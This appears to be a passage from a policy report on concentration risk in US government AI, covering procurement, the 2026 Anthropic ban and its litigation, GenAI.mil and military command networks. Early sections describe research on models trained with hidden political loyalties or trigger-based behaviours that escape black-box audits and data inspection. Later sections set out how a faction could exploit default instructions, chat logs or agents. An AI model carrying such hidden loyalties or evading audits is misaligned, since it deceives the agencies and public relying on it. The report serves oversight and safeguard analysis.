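Governments in other countries also tend to buy from Microsoft, whose office software is already widely used. Microsoft has held more than £1 billion in British contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the next largest supplier, according to *Fault Lines* (2026). iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* reports that 67 Australian federal bodies hold about 29,000 paid Copilot licenses. The Australian figure is available because Senator Jane Hume asked each body what it subscribed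 to. Members of Congress and state legislators could ask the same question.

### What a shared model carries with it

A secret loyalty trained into a shared model would be a common-cause failure, because it would affect even the agencies that have their own contracts and accounts. Testing the model before use might not reveal it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a hidden bias toward one politician. Testers who could only question the models found the bias only when they already knew which politician the models favored, and even then they usually missed it. Inspecting the training data worked better, but a government buying a commercial model can rarely do that.

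Inspecting the data can also miss a hidden behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a second copy of the model on these lists, and it still answered in English. Then they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael and never when it didn't, although no list contained a word of German. An inspector who trained a test model on only the 5,000 suspicious lists would have found nothing wrong.

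Clarke and colleagues think the ordinary lists supplied a contrast. In the original 5,000, the name and the task always appeared together, so nothing taught the model to connect German with the name. The same thing happened with worse behavior. When the researchers mixed examples of cheating on tests with honest ones, the share of harmful or hostile answers under a particular instruction rose from about 7% to 16%.

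In these experiments, the researchers used two small language models and data they had designed for the purpose. They did not test the method on models as large as those governments buy, or in the earlier and much longer stage of training. Training a model to serve a politician across many situations is also harder than training it to speak German. The work is therefore only weak evidence about how likely a secret loyalty is in any product on sale today, though it is decent evidence that checking data piece by piece can fail.

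*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the only agencies able to look for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which has great leverage over AI companies and might want a loyal model for itself. The foundation therefore wants an evaluator outside the executive branch. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* joins Forethought in advising governments to buy from several suppliers, and adds that their testing tools should come from someone other than the company being tested. Both suggestions would help only if officials know which agencies depend on which models, which they cannot currently learn from the inventory.

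### What a supplier can do after the sale

How much control a supplier keeps depends on where the model runs. If an agency uses a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier can update or withdraw it. A new version may treat the same question differently, and Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* advises agencies to record which version they used and test its behavior. A supplier can also withdraw a model quickly. According to the newsletter *Tech Extra The Model You Downloaded*, Anthropic suspended two models worldwide in June 2026 because it could not check users' nationality, as a new government directive required, and restored them when the government lifted the restriction.

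A supplier has less control over a model on a classified network with no internet connection, because somebody inside has to install each update. It has almost no control over a model that an agency has downloaded and runs on its own computers. These arrangements protect the agency from sudden changes and remote sabotage, but they do not remove anything the supplier put into the model during training, and they may slow later repairs.

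They also weaken the supplier's ability to refuse. A company that finds its model being used to hunt down judges can cut off access if the model runs on the company's servers. If the government holds a copy, the company can only complain or sue. In the spring of 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, officials were drafting purchasing rules that would go further by making suppliers grant the government an irrevocable right to use their models for any lawful purpose. The right would not cover crimes, but the executive branch would decide what was lawful until a court disagreed.

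Having more suppliers makes each refusal less powerful. *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so Anthropic's objection to some military uses could cause real trouble. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies. That helps against a disloyal supplier, but it also means that a president who wants help with something unlawful needs only one of the eight to agree. A refusal would still matter if several companies had written the same limits into their contracts, or if the law required all of them to refuse the same plainly illegal orders.

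## Whether a central order on AI models reaches every agency

The White House can steer agencies' AI through standing rules on buying and using it, or through a direct order. The standing rules leave most decisions to the agencies. The most sweeping direct order so far came in February 2026, when President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. At least 14 departments and agencies responded quickly, including some with a tradition of independence from the president.

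### What the standing rules allow

OMB's April 2025 memo M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI. Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer. Before relying on a high-impact system, an agency must test it, assess its likely effects, train the staff who run it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that falls short. But OMB does not test the systems itself, and an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement after recording the reasons and reporting the waiver to OMB.

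The other memo, M-25-22, governs purchasing. It directs agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier and bars suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent. Neither memo covers national security systems, which include many of the systems a faction would most want to control.

Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under M-26-04, OMB's December memo on carrying out the order, agencies must write these principles into their contracts and get basic documentation from suppliers, along with a way for users to report bad answers. If a supplier breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. "Neutral" is vague enough that an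 official could call an inconvenient refusal biased. But each agency enforces its own contracts, so one agency's finding does not remove a model from the others.

GSA's AI contract clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, binds suppliers directly. It applies when the government buys a language model, or a product that depends on one, and the model handles government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that suppliers must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass most of the terms on to subcontractors who build or run the model. The clause does not cover AI that a contractor uses only in its internal systems. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which let the agency use it before formal rulemaking.

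After consulting on earlier drafts, GSA dropped the clause's separate definitions for companies that develop, integrate and operate models. It added a category for records that reveal how the government works or what its unpublished priorities are. Preventing suppliers from examining these records would better protect government secrets, but it would also make it harder for a supplier to notice an agency misusing its model.

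The final version also clarifies that the clause overrides a supplier's terms of service where they conflict. Suppliers often use those terms to forbid particular uses of their models, and these limits apply only if they are compatible with the clause.

Under these rules, agency officials run the tests, grant the waivers and decide whether a supplier has broken its contract, so no one in the White House can use the rules to change every agency's AI single-handedly. A president who wanted to use them to ban a supplier everywhere would need many officials to reach the same conclusion, though Trump banned Anthropic without using them.

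### Two restrictions the Pentagon would not accept

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin's August 27 ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), describes how the negotiations broke down.

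Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services, which turned the disagreement with Anthropic into a rule for all the department's AI suppliers.

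Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that Claude is essential to it.

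Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defense. The department did not make its formal determination until March 3.

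### Who stopped using Claude

Anthropic sued 18 departments and agencies. Documents that the government gave the court show what most of them did:

| Department or agency | Action | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi | February 27 |
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | Blocked access to Claude | February 27 |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced that it was ending all use | February 27 |
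| State | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic | From February 27 |
| Health and Human Services | Said it would disable Claude, then sought alternatives | From February 27 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Rejected a request to use Claude, then announced a general ban | From February 28 |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | About February 28 |
| Treasury | Announced that it was ending all use, and removed Claude within the week | March 2 |
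| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance | March 3 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to make Claude inaccessible | By early March |
| Energy | Its nuclear security agency paused work that used Claude | By early March |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks | By early March |
| Commerce | Several offices removed Anthropic's products | Early March |
| Defense | Gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products | March 5 |
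| Social Security, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts, the Executive Office of the President | No evidence of any action | None |

Separate budgets and different uses for Claude did little to slow the agencies down. The reason given in an instruction at the State Department was "[p]er POTUS", meaning the president. Formal independence did little to slow agencies either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude the day after Trump's post, a Saturday, and the Securities and Exchange Commission acted soon afterward. This was four months before *Trump v. Slaughter* made it easier for presidents to fire members of such commissions.

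The Pentagon, which had started the dispute, gave itself the most time to phase out Claude. It and its contractors had built Claude into sensitive systems, and even Trump's order allowed it a long phase-out. Dependence on a product seems to have delayed its removal more than an agency's legal independence did. Such dependence could hinder a plot to capture the state's AI by slowing the replacement of a law-abiding model, but it could also slow the removal of a disloyal one.

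GSA's decision also removed Claude from its shared platform, USAi, for more than 20 other agencies at once. Agencies that reached Claude only through USAi had no decision to make, while those with their own contracts had to tell someone to cancel them. Those extra steps took only days in this case, but they created records that Anthropic could use in court.

The last row of the table does not show that the four bodies listed there defied the president. One of them, the Executive Office of the President, consists of the president's own staff and advisers. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that the four had carried out the order, but they may have had no Claude to remove. Social Security's entries in the AI inventory fit that explanation but don't prove it, since they name OpenAI and Microsoft as suppliers of high-impact systems.

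The figure of 14 out of 18 is also not a compliance rate for the whole government, because Anthropic chose whom to sue and presumably had better evidence against some agencies than others. The government argued that the record did not show every agency complying immediately. Still, the order clearly reached well beyond the military dispute that prompted it. The 14 include Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs and Energy, four of the five agencies that reported the most uses of AI in 2025.

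### Who got it back

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's directive and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's, but delayed these restrictions for a week to give the government time to appeal. By the end of that week, the ban had been in place for nearly five weeks, long enough for agencies to move staff to other products. The injunction did not require anyone to switch back. The Pentagon, for example, could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

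Some agencies did return to Anthropic. By mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's powerful new model. The NSA did so even though it is part of the Defense Department, which was still arguing in court that Anthropic could not be trusted. OMB was reportedly preparing procedures for other agencies to use Mythos. By late 2026, OPM was again offering Claude to its staff, and GSA was selling it to agencies at a discount.

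It is hard to say how much of this was due to the court. On April 7, within a week of the injunction taking effect, Anthropic announced its plan to use Mythos for cyber defense. Agencies therefore had a new reason to want the company's products at about the same time as the injunction gave them legal room to use them. By April 17, White House officials were themselves discussing ways to work with Anthropic. An agency that resumed buying from the company was therefore not necessarily defying the president, who may have had less interest in enforcing the ban.

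### Why Lin ruled against the government

In August, Lin made most of the protection permanent, mainly because she found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Trump and Hegseth had both accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin read as a reference to public pressure. The Pentagon wrote in its risk memo that the danger had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet Anthropic had kept its two restrictions for about two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given it a Top Secret facility clearance and praised its work.

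The government had also violated the company's right to due process by blacklisting it without giving it a chance to respond. A response might have made a difference. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned in the risk memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that it could not reach a deployed model. The government then argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version.

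Lin also found that the designation violated the statute it relied on, section 3252 of the laws governing the military. That section covers the risk that an "adversary" will secretly sabotage or subvert a system, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. Hegseth was supposed to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters did not mention any. Pentagon regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael provided the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. A day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

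Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic had even less legal support. The government conceded that no statute authorized it. But an order can do damage before anyone challenges it in court. More than 100 corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had already replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic argued that neither the Constitution nor any statute let Trump order every agency to drop a supplier, whatever his motive. Lin rejected the claim because Anthropic had not developed it. The company cited four purchasing statutes only in passing, and the Supreme Court has held that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Lin did not rule that presidents have this power, but a future president who gave a neutral reason, and gave the supplier notice and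 a hearing, would avoid Anthropic's strongest arguments against such an order.

Four bodies won on every claim only because Anthropic could not show that they had done anything to it, and Lin did not praise them for holding out.

Five others (Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA) won on one narrower claim, under a statute that forbids agencies to issue orders or sanctions without legal authority. Lin applied the statute only to final decisions, and although these agencies had taken steps to comply, the record did not show that they had finished deciding. They still lost on free speech and due process. The remaining nine, including Defense, lost on all three claims. They had argued that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping", which was hard to believe when so many had announced that they were following the president's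 order.

Lin's final order bars the agencies from enforcing the directives and sets aside the section 3252 designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The government's appeal of her March injunction was still open at the Ninth Circuit in October.

### The Pentagon's victory in the other court

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must challenge exclusions under that law in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April its judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case, which left contractors unable to use Claude on defense contracts, MeriTalk reported. On September 25, two of the three judges upheld the exclusion.

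The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reads much of the same dispute differently. Lin had concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for its criticism. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

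The wording of the statutes may explain part of the difference. Section 3252 refers to sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law refers to sabotage or other manipulation by "any person". The majority relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. In one such incident in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin regarded this as a misunderstanding that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix.

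This reasoning creates a problem for anyone who hopes, as O'Keefe and colleagues do, that AI will refuse unlawful orders. If a department can treat a trained refusal as a security risk, it can legally remove a supplier whose model might obstruct it. The majority was considering limits on lawful uses, so a court might well treat a refusal to commit crimes differently. But officials planning something unlawful would probably not call it unlawful when they excluded the supplier.

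The Pentagon's side has a serious argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in a statement from the institute that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters did not elect Amodei, and another supplier might impose limits that most people would find foolish. Congress could reduce the need for a company's veto by deciding which uses of AI to forbid, since officials could not then dismiss the limits as a supplier's preferences.

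The 2018 law would also slow a government-wide ban, because the head of each agency must state in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth's decision therefore applies only to his own department. A president could press other agency heads to make the same finding and dismiss those who refused, but a court could examine each written finding.

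On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the other agencies that Lin ruled against cannot carry out Trump's ban.

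### An easy order to obey

Removing a chatbot is easy for an agency. An administrator blocks an account, employees complain for a week or two, and a rival product does most of the same work. Nobody has to harm a member of the public or sign a document that might later be evidence of a crime. The agencies' claim that they were just doing IT housekeeping failed in court, but it shows how an official could follow the order without feeling responsible for anything serious.

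An order to use AI against the president's critics would be harder to carry out, because someone would have to choose the targets, give the system access to their records and act on the results. Treasury dropped Claude within a week in 2026, which suggests that an agency's separate budget and contracts would not stop its leaders from carrying out such an order. But it is little evidence of whether Treasury's leaders would agree to audit a president's enemies, which their predecessors under Nixon declined to do.

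The ban could still help a faction indirectly, by removing a supplier that objects and frightening the others. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about how AI could go wrong. A supplier that saw Anthropic stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue might accept the next "all lawful uses" clause without arguing.

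Most of the visible resistance in this episode came from a supplier and then a court, and both have limits as safeguards against capture. Anthropic could afford to refuse and to hire lawyers, which a small company dependent on one federal contract might not. Lin's ruling also protects a supplier's right to criticize the government more than its right to keep a contract. She wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). If officials had quietly let the contract end, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case, and the government would still have lost the supplier that objected.

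Lin could also act within a month because the president and the defense secretary had announced their orders, and much of their motive, on social media. A faction that misused AI would try to keep its orders secret, and the supplier might never find out. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which were only promises in a contract. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see those scores either, so someone inside the government would have to notice them and report any misuse.

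## GenAI.mil as a shared AI platform for the armed services

The armed services used to build or buy their own chatbots, and one service could block another's. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, named after the military's main unclassified network. It gained 80,000 users in three months and 700,000 before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Staff in other services could use it, but in April 2025 the Army blocked it from Army networks.

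The Army had its own research chatbot, CamoGPT. In 2025 it added the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, under a contract with Ask Sage worth up to $49 million. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* lists OpenAI, Google and Mistral among the workspace's model suppliers. Within weeks, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) gave Ask Sage another $10 million to extend the workspace to the Joint Staff and to combatant commands worldwide, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025).

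The services' AI was therefore already less separate than the list of tools suggests. But the Army had alternatives to NIPRGPT, so it could block the tool and soldiers would still have other AI to use.

### From launch to two million users

GenAI.mil appeared on military computers on December 9, 2025, in a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". People in at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed it was genuine. Hegseth expected everyone to log in and start using the platform immediately.

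The Air Force then closed NIPRGPT on December 31, months earlier than planned. Users had three weeks to move their work, without an export tool. They would lose access to their chats, and their files would not move to GenAI.mil automatically, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Finished memos and slides should already have been in official archives, so users mainly risked losing drafts and conversations. An investigator might want those records, and the Air Force's memo did not make clear what would happen to the stored copies.

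By early February 2026, five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, as DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports. The Navy made it mandatory, while the Army adopted it but kept its older models available.

The sixth branch, the Coast Guard, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. According to MyCG's *AI tools update* (2026), Coast Guard members could use GenAI.mil in July but still had Homeland Security's DHSChat and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and the service was building an assistant called Ask Hamilton. The Coast Guard also has its own AI office and rules of behavior, described in its *ALCOAST 498/25* (2025). Someone who gained control of GenAI.mil could therefore reach Coast Guard users, but those users would have other tools available.

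GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users by early February, 1.3 million by May and 1.7 million by the end of August. The latest figure, from Graham, is more than two million users in a single week in September. Some of the Pentagon's claims about this growth are doubtful. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). But eleven days later, the CDAO (2026) said that only 1.6 million people had ever used the platform. The December figure also looks low, since 700,000 people had tried NIPRGPT alone.

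Gemini was the only model on the platform until the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August, more than six months after announcing that it would add ChatGPT. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an official said that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, and that people should be able to choose.

### Who runs the platform

The CDAO answers to Michael, who also led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, and Michael answers to Hegseth. The platform's main help desk is in the secretary's office. The services keep some authority over their own staff. For example, the Marine Corps' *ENTERPRISE GENERATIVE ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AVAILABILITY AND GOVERNANCE* (2026) requires any unit that wants a separate AI tool to get approval from the deputy commandant for information. That official can stop Marines from building an alternative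 to GenAI.mil, but the message gives the official no say over how the platform works.

Much of what would matter to a faction is not public:

| Power | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Administering accounts | The CDAO is responsible for the platform | Who has administrator rights, and how many people do |
| Approving models | The CDAO holds the contracts, and each model needs security clearance | Which official makes the final decision, and after what tests |
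| Setting default instructions | OpenAI describes safeguards in both its models and the platform | What the instructions say, and who can change them |
| Keeping logs | The platform saves users' chats, and the Pentagon counts prompts and agents | How long it keeps the contents, and who can read them |
| Cutting off access | Marines who enter forbidden data can face discipline | Who can suspend a person, a unit or a whole service, and whether anyone else must agree |

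The most important gap may concern the default instructions, the standing text that a model receives with every question. A change to them could affect millions of answers without any user seeing it. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports OpenAI's assurance about safeguards, along with its commitment to support "all lawful uses". The assurance does not make clear whether one administrator could change the instructions for all three models at once.

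The Department of the Air Force disclosed more about NIPRGPT. Its *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) told users that the department logged and audited everything they did. Users had to accept that the government could inspect their data at any time, including to investigate misconduct or for counterintelligence. The FAQ also said that a military team had tested the models by attacking them, and that a separate defense agency watched for intrusions. The warning about monitoring is standard on the Pentagon's computers, so it probably covers GenAI.mil's users too.

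The secrecy is partly justified, because a published list of administrators would help foreign hackers. But the Pentagon could disclose, without naming anyone, whether it uses safeguards such as two-person approval.

### What people use it for

Most of the work done on GenAI.mil is ordinary. Michael described staff writing job descriptions and drafting reports to Congress, and he stressed that the platform was for "the average employee" rather than troops in combat. The military has other AI for warfighting.

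Users have also built their own agents, which carry out a repeated task with less supervision than a chatbot. They created more than 100,000 in under five weeks in the spring of 2026 with Google's Agent Designer, for jobs such as drafting after-action reports, analyzing operational data and reviewing images. By May there were hundreds of thousands. The Pentagon has not released error rates for the platform, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. These agents all predate the addition of ChatGPT and Grok to the platform, so moving them to another company's model could take considerable work, as it did for State Department employees when they lost Claude.

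The CDAO also releases agents. A faction might find these more useful than user-made ones, because one altered agent from a trusted office could spread across the services.

Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's office, said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through the government's resignation program and that AI was helping the remaining staff cope. When a team had too few people to write a report for Congress, he told them to use GenAI.mil. They came back about a week later and called the result their best in five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). This is a small example of AI reducing the harm to leaders from losing experienced employees, a harm that Bednar regards as a restraint on presidents. Software under the secretary's control is also drafting some of the documents that Congress uses to oversee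 him. People still check the drafts, but they may not notice if the model leaves something out.

### The move to classified networks

GenAI.mil is still limited to unclassified material, but the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements would put commercial AI on networks for secret and more tightly restricted information. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names the eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their tools are meant to combine data, help staff understand a situation and support decisions in "complex operational environments". The agreements cover warfighting and intelligence as well as office work, and permit any "lawful operational use".

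It is unclear from the release whether the tools will share one platform. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting second-in-command, wanted to extend GenAI.mil to the classified networks and make it available to anyone with a military identity card. The military's AI would remain much more dispersed if the eight suppliers were on separate systems than if one set of administrators managed them all.

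Suppliers will also be less able to monitor how their AI is used on those networks. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter in April urging the company to refuse classified military work, partly because Google cannot see what customers do with its AI on a network with no outside connection.

### How much separation remains

GenAI.mil has clearly put most of the services' office AI on one platform. Five services that could once have chosen different administrators now rely mainly on the same ones, and the Army would find it much harder to block a system that the secretary has told everyone to use. The main exceptions are older tools that survived, such as CamoGPT, which the Marine Corps still allowed in January 2026.

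The choice of models has changed less. Moving people from NIPRGPT to a platform with only Gemini probably narrowed it for a while, but users now have three models, and the Army's workspace already offered models from two of the same suppliers. Most data also remains outside the platform. The Marine Corps forbids personally identifiable information and health records on GenAI.mil, though it plans to connect some of its own data sources.

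Hegseth could already give orders to the Army and the Navy, so GenAI.mil gives him little new formal power. But it does reduce the number of people who have to act on an instruction about AI. Previously, each service's technical staff had to change its own system, and any of them might have questioned the instruction. Now a few people at the CDAO may be enough to make the change.

### What would make it useful in a coup

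A faction gains little from controlling software that fills in travel forms, but three changes could make GenAI.mil more valuable to a faction, and each is already partly under way.

Officers might start to rely on GenAI.mil for advice about their orders. In June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto the platform, so an officer can now look up a rule there and ask a chatbot what it means. Someone who controlled the default instructions could make the models describe an unlawful deployment as routine or omit the regulation against it. Forethought's scenario of a hacked military adviser depends on officers trusting such advice. GenAI.mil has enough users for this scenario, but there is no evidence that commanders would believe a chatbot over a military lawyer or a superior. When people doubted the pop-up in December, they waited to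 hear from Hegseth. A faction that included the defense secretary could send a memo instead, so a corrupted adviser would be more useful to plotters lower in the chain of command.

The department could also use the platform for personnel decisions. A faction that wanted to rank officers by loyalty would need their records, which the ban on personal information should keep off the platform, but the department can lift its own ban. The saved conversations could also reveal which officers had asked whether an order was legal. A faction might need only permission to read the logs to find those officers, which makes this a more immediate danger than the other two.

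The third change would be a connection to operational systems. In January the Marine Corps listed four planned additions to GenAI.mil: classified versions, links to its own data, tools for building agents, and an API that would let other software connect to the platform. The agent tools arrived within a few months, but the Coast Guard was still waiting for the API in July. An agent that drafts an order to move fuel or ammunition still needs a person to send it. With a connection to a logistics system, the agent could enter the order itself, and nobody in the supply office would have a chance to question it. The Marine Corps still lists Maven, the military's targeting and data system, as a separate platform.

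A faction could also do harm by switching the platform off for selected units. This would be a nuisance today, but more serious if headquarters used the platform to plan unit movements. A CDAO task force is already using GenAI.mil to streamline work in the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. If those units came to depend on it, losing access could slow them down when they might be needed to stop a coup. The Army's older tools could keep them working if the Army kept paying for them and the CDAO could not shut them off too.

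## Joining the services' networks for command and control

GenAI.mil handles office work. The Pentagon is also joining the networks that commanders use in combat, which the Army, Navy and Air Force built separately. A Navy ship that spots a target may have no direct way to pass it to an Army rocket battery. Keeping these networks apart doesn't stop one person from commanding all the forces, because the law already gives one person that power.

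### Who commands American forces

The services recruit, train and equip troops, then provide them to combatant commands, which carry out operations with forces from several services. Of the 11 combatant commands, seven cover regions and four do a particular job worldwide, such as transport. Orders for operations run from the president to the defense secretary and then to the combatant commander, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may pass orders along but has no authority to command anyone.

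This arrangement took decades to settle. After World War II, President Truman wanted the services to work together more closely, but others feared a unified military would become too powerful for civilians to control. As a compromise, the Joint Chiefs became advisers with no command authority. Some observers blamed the failed 1980 mission in Iran, Operation Eagle Claw, partly on confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge. Congress clarified the chain of command in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986.

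Separate networks limit how much a commander can see and how quickly different forces can act together. Better technology can remove those limits without any change in the law. Separate networks don't give the Army a legal veto over what the Navy does, or give either service a veto over the president.

The president can also change the usual route for orders, because the statute that sets out the chain of command begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). But a White House that wanted to direct a distant brigade directly would struggle to find out where the brigade was and what it could do. A joined-up network could give the president's staff that information.

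The National Guard is different because its troops have two possible commanders. In *Joint Session Testimony*, Knight (2026) described three kinds of Guard duty to Vermont's legislature. On state active duty, the state pays and the governor commands. On Title 32 duty, the federal government pays but the state still commands. On Title 10 duty, Guard members are federal troops under the president. Kansas law, for example, gives the governor "supreme command" until the United States calls the troops into its service, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Some states also have their own defense forces, which the federal government cannot take over. Separate state command is a legal barrier, but for the Guard it lasts only until the federal government calls up the unit.

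### From a sensor to an order

The Pentagon's effort to connect the services' networks is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. It is a concept guiding many programs, and no single contract or machine will deliver it. The Pentagon set out its goals in 2019 and later widened them to include allies. The original promise was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told auditors that people now regard that idea as unrealistic.

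In many operations centers, analysts still read data from several screens and type it into another system. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) calls this the "swivel chair" approach. CJADC2 is meant to replace it with shared data that software can search and analyze.

Suppose that a truck carrying a missile launcher is threatening ships in a strait. With a joined-up system, the response could go like this:

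1. An Air Force drone films the truck. Image-recognition software flags it and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen.
2. The system shows the truck on a map with Navy radar data, intercepted signals, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. The analyst checks that it really is a launcher.
3. The software finds a jet, a destroyer and an Army rocket battery that could hit the truck. It ranks them by how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it would need.
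4. An officer with the authority to approve the strike chooses the rocket battery and sends the order from the same screen.
5. The battery fires, and the drone's video shows whether it hit the truck.

The truck is invented, but the steps follow the description in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next.

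An analyst, an officer and the battery's crew could each still refuse to take part, but the software has removed the people who carried information between them. Those people saw what was happening and could have told someone, even though nobody had asked them to judge whether a strike was lawful.

### The programs being joined

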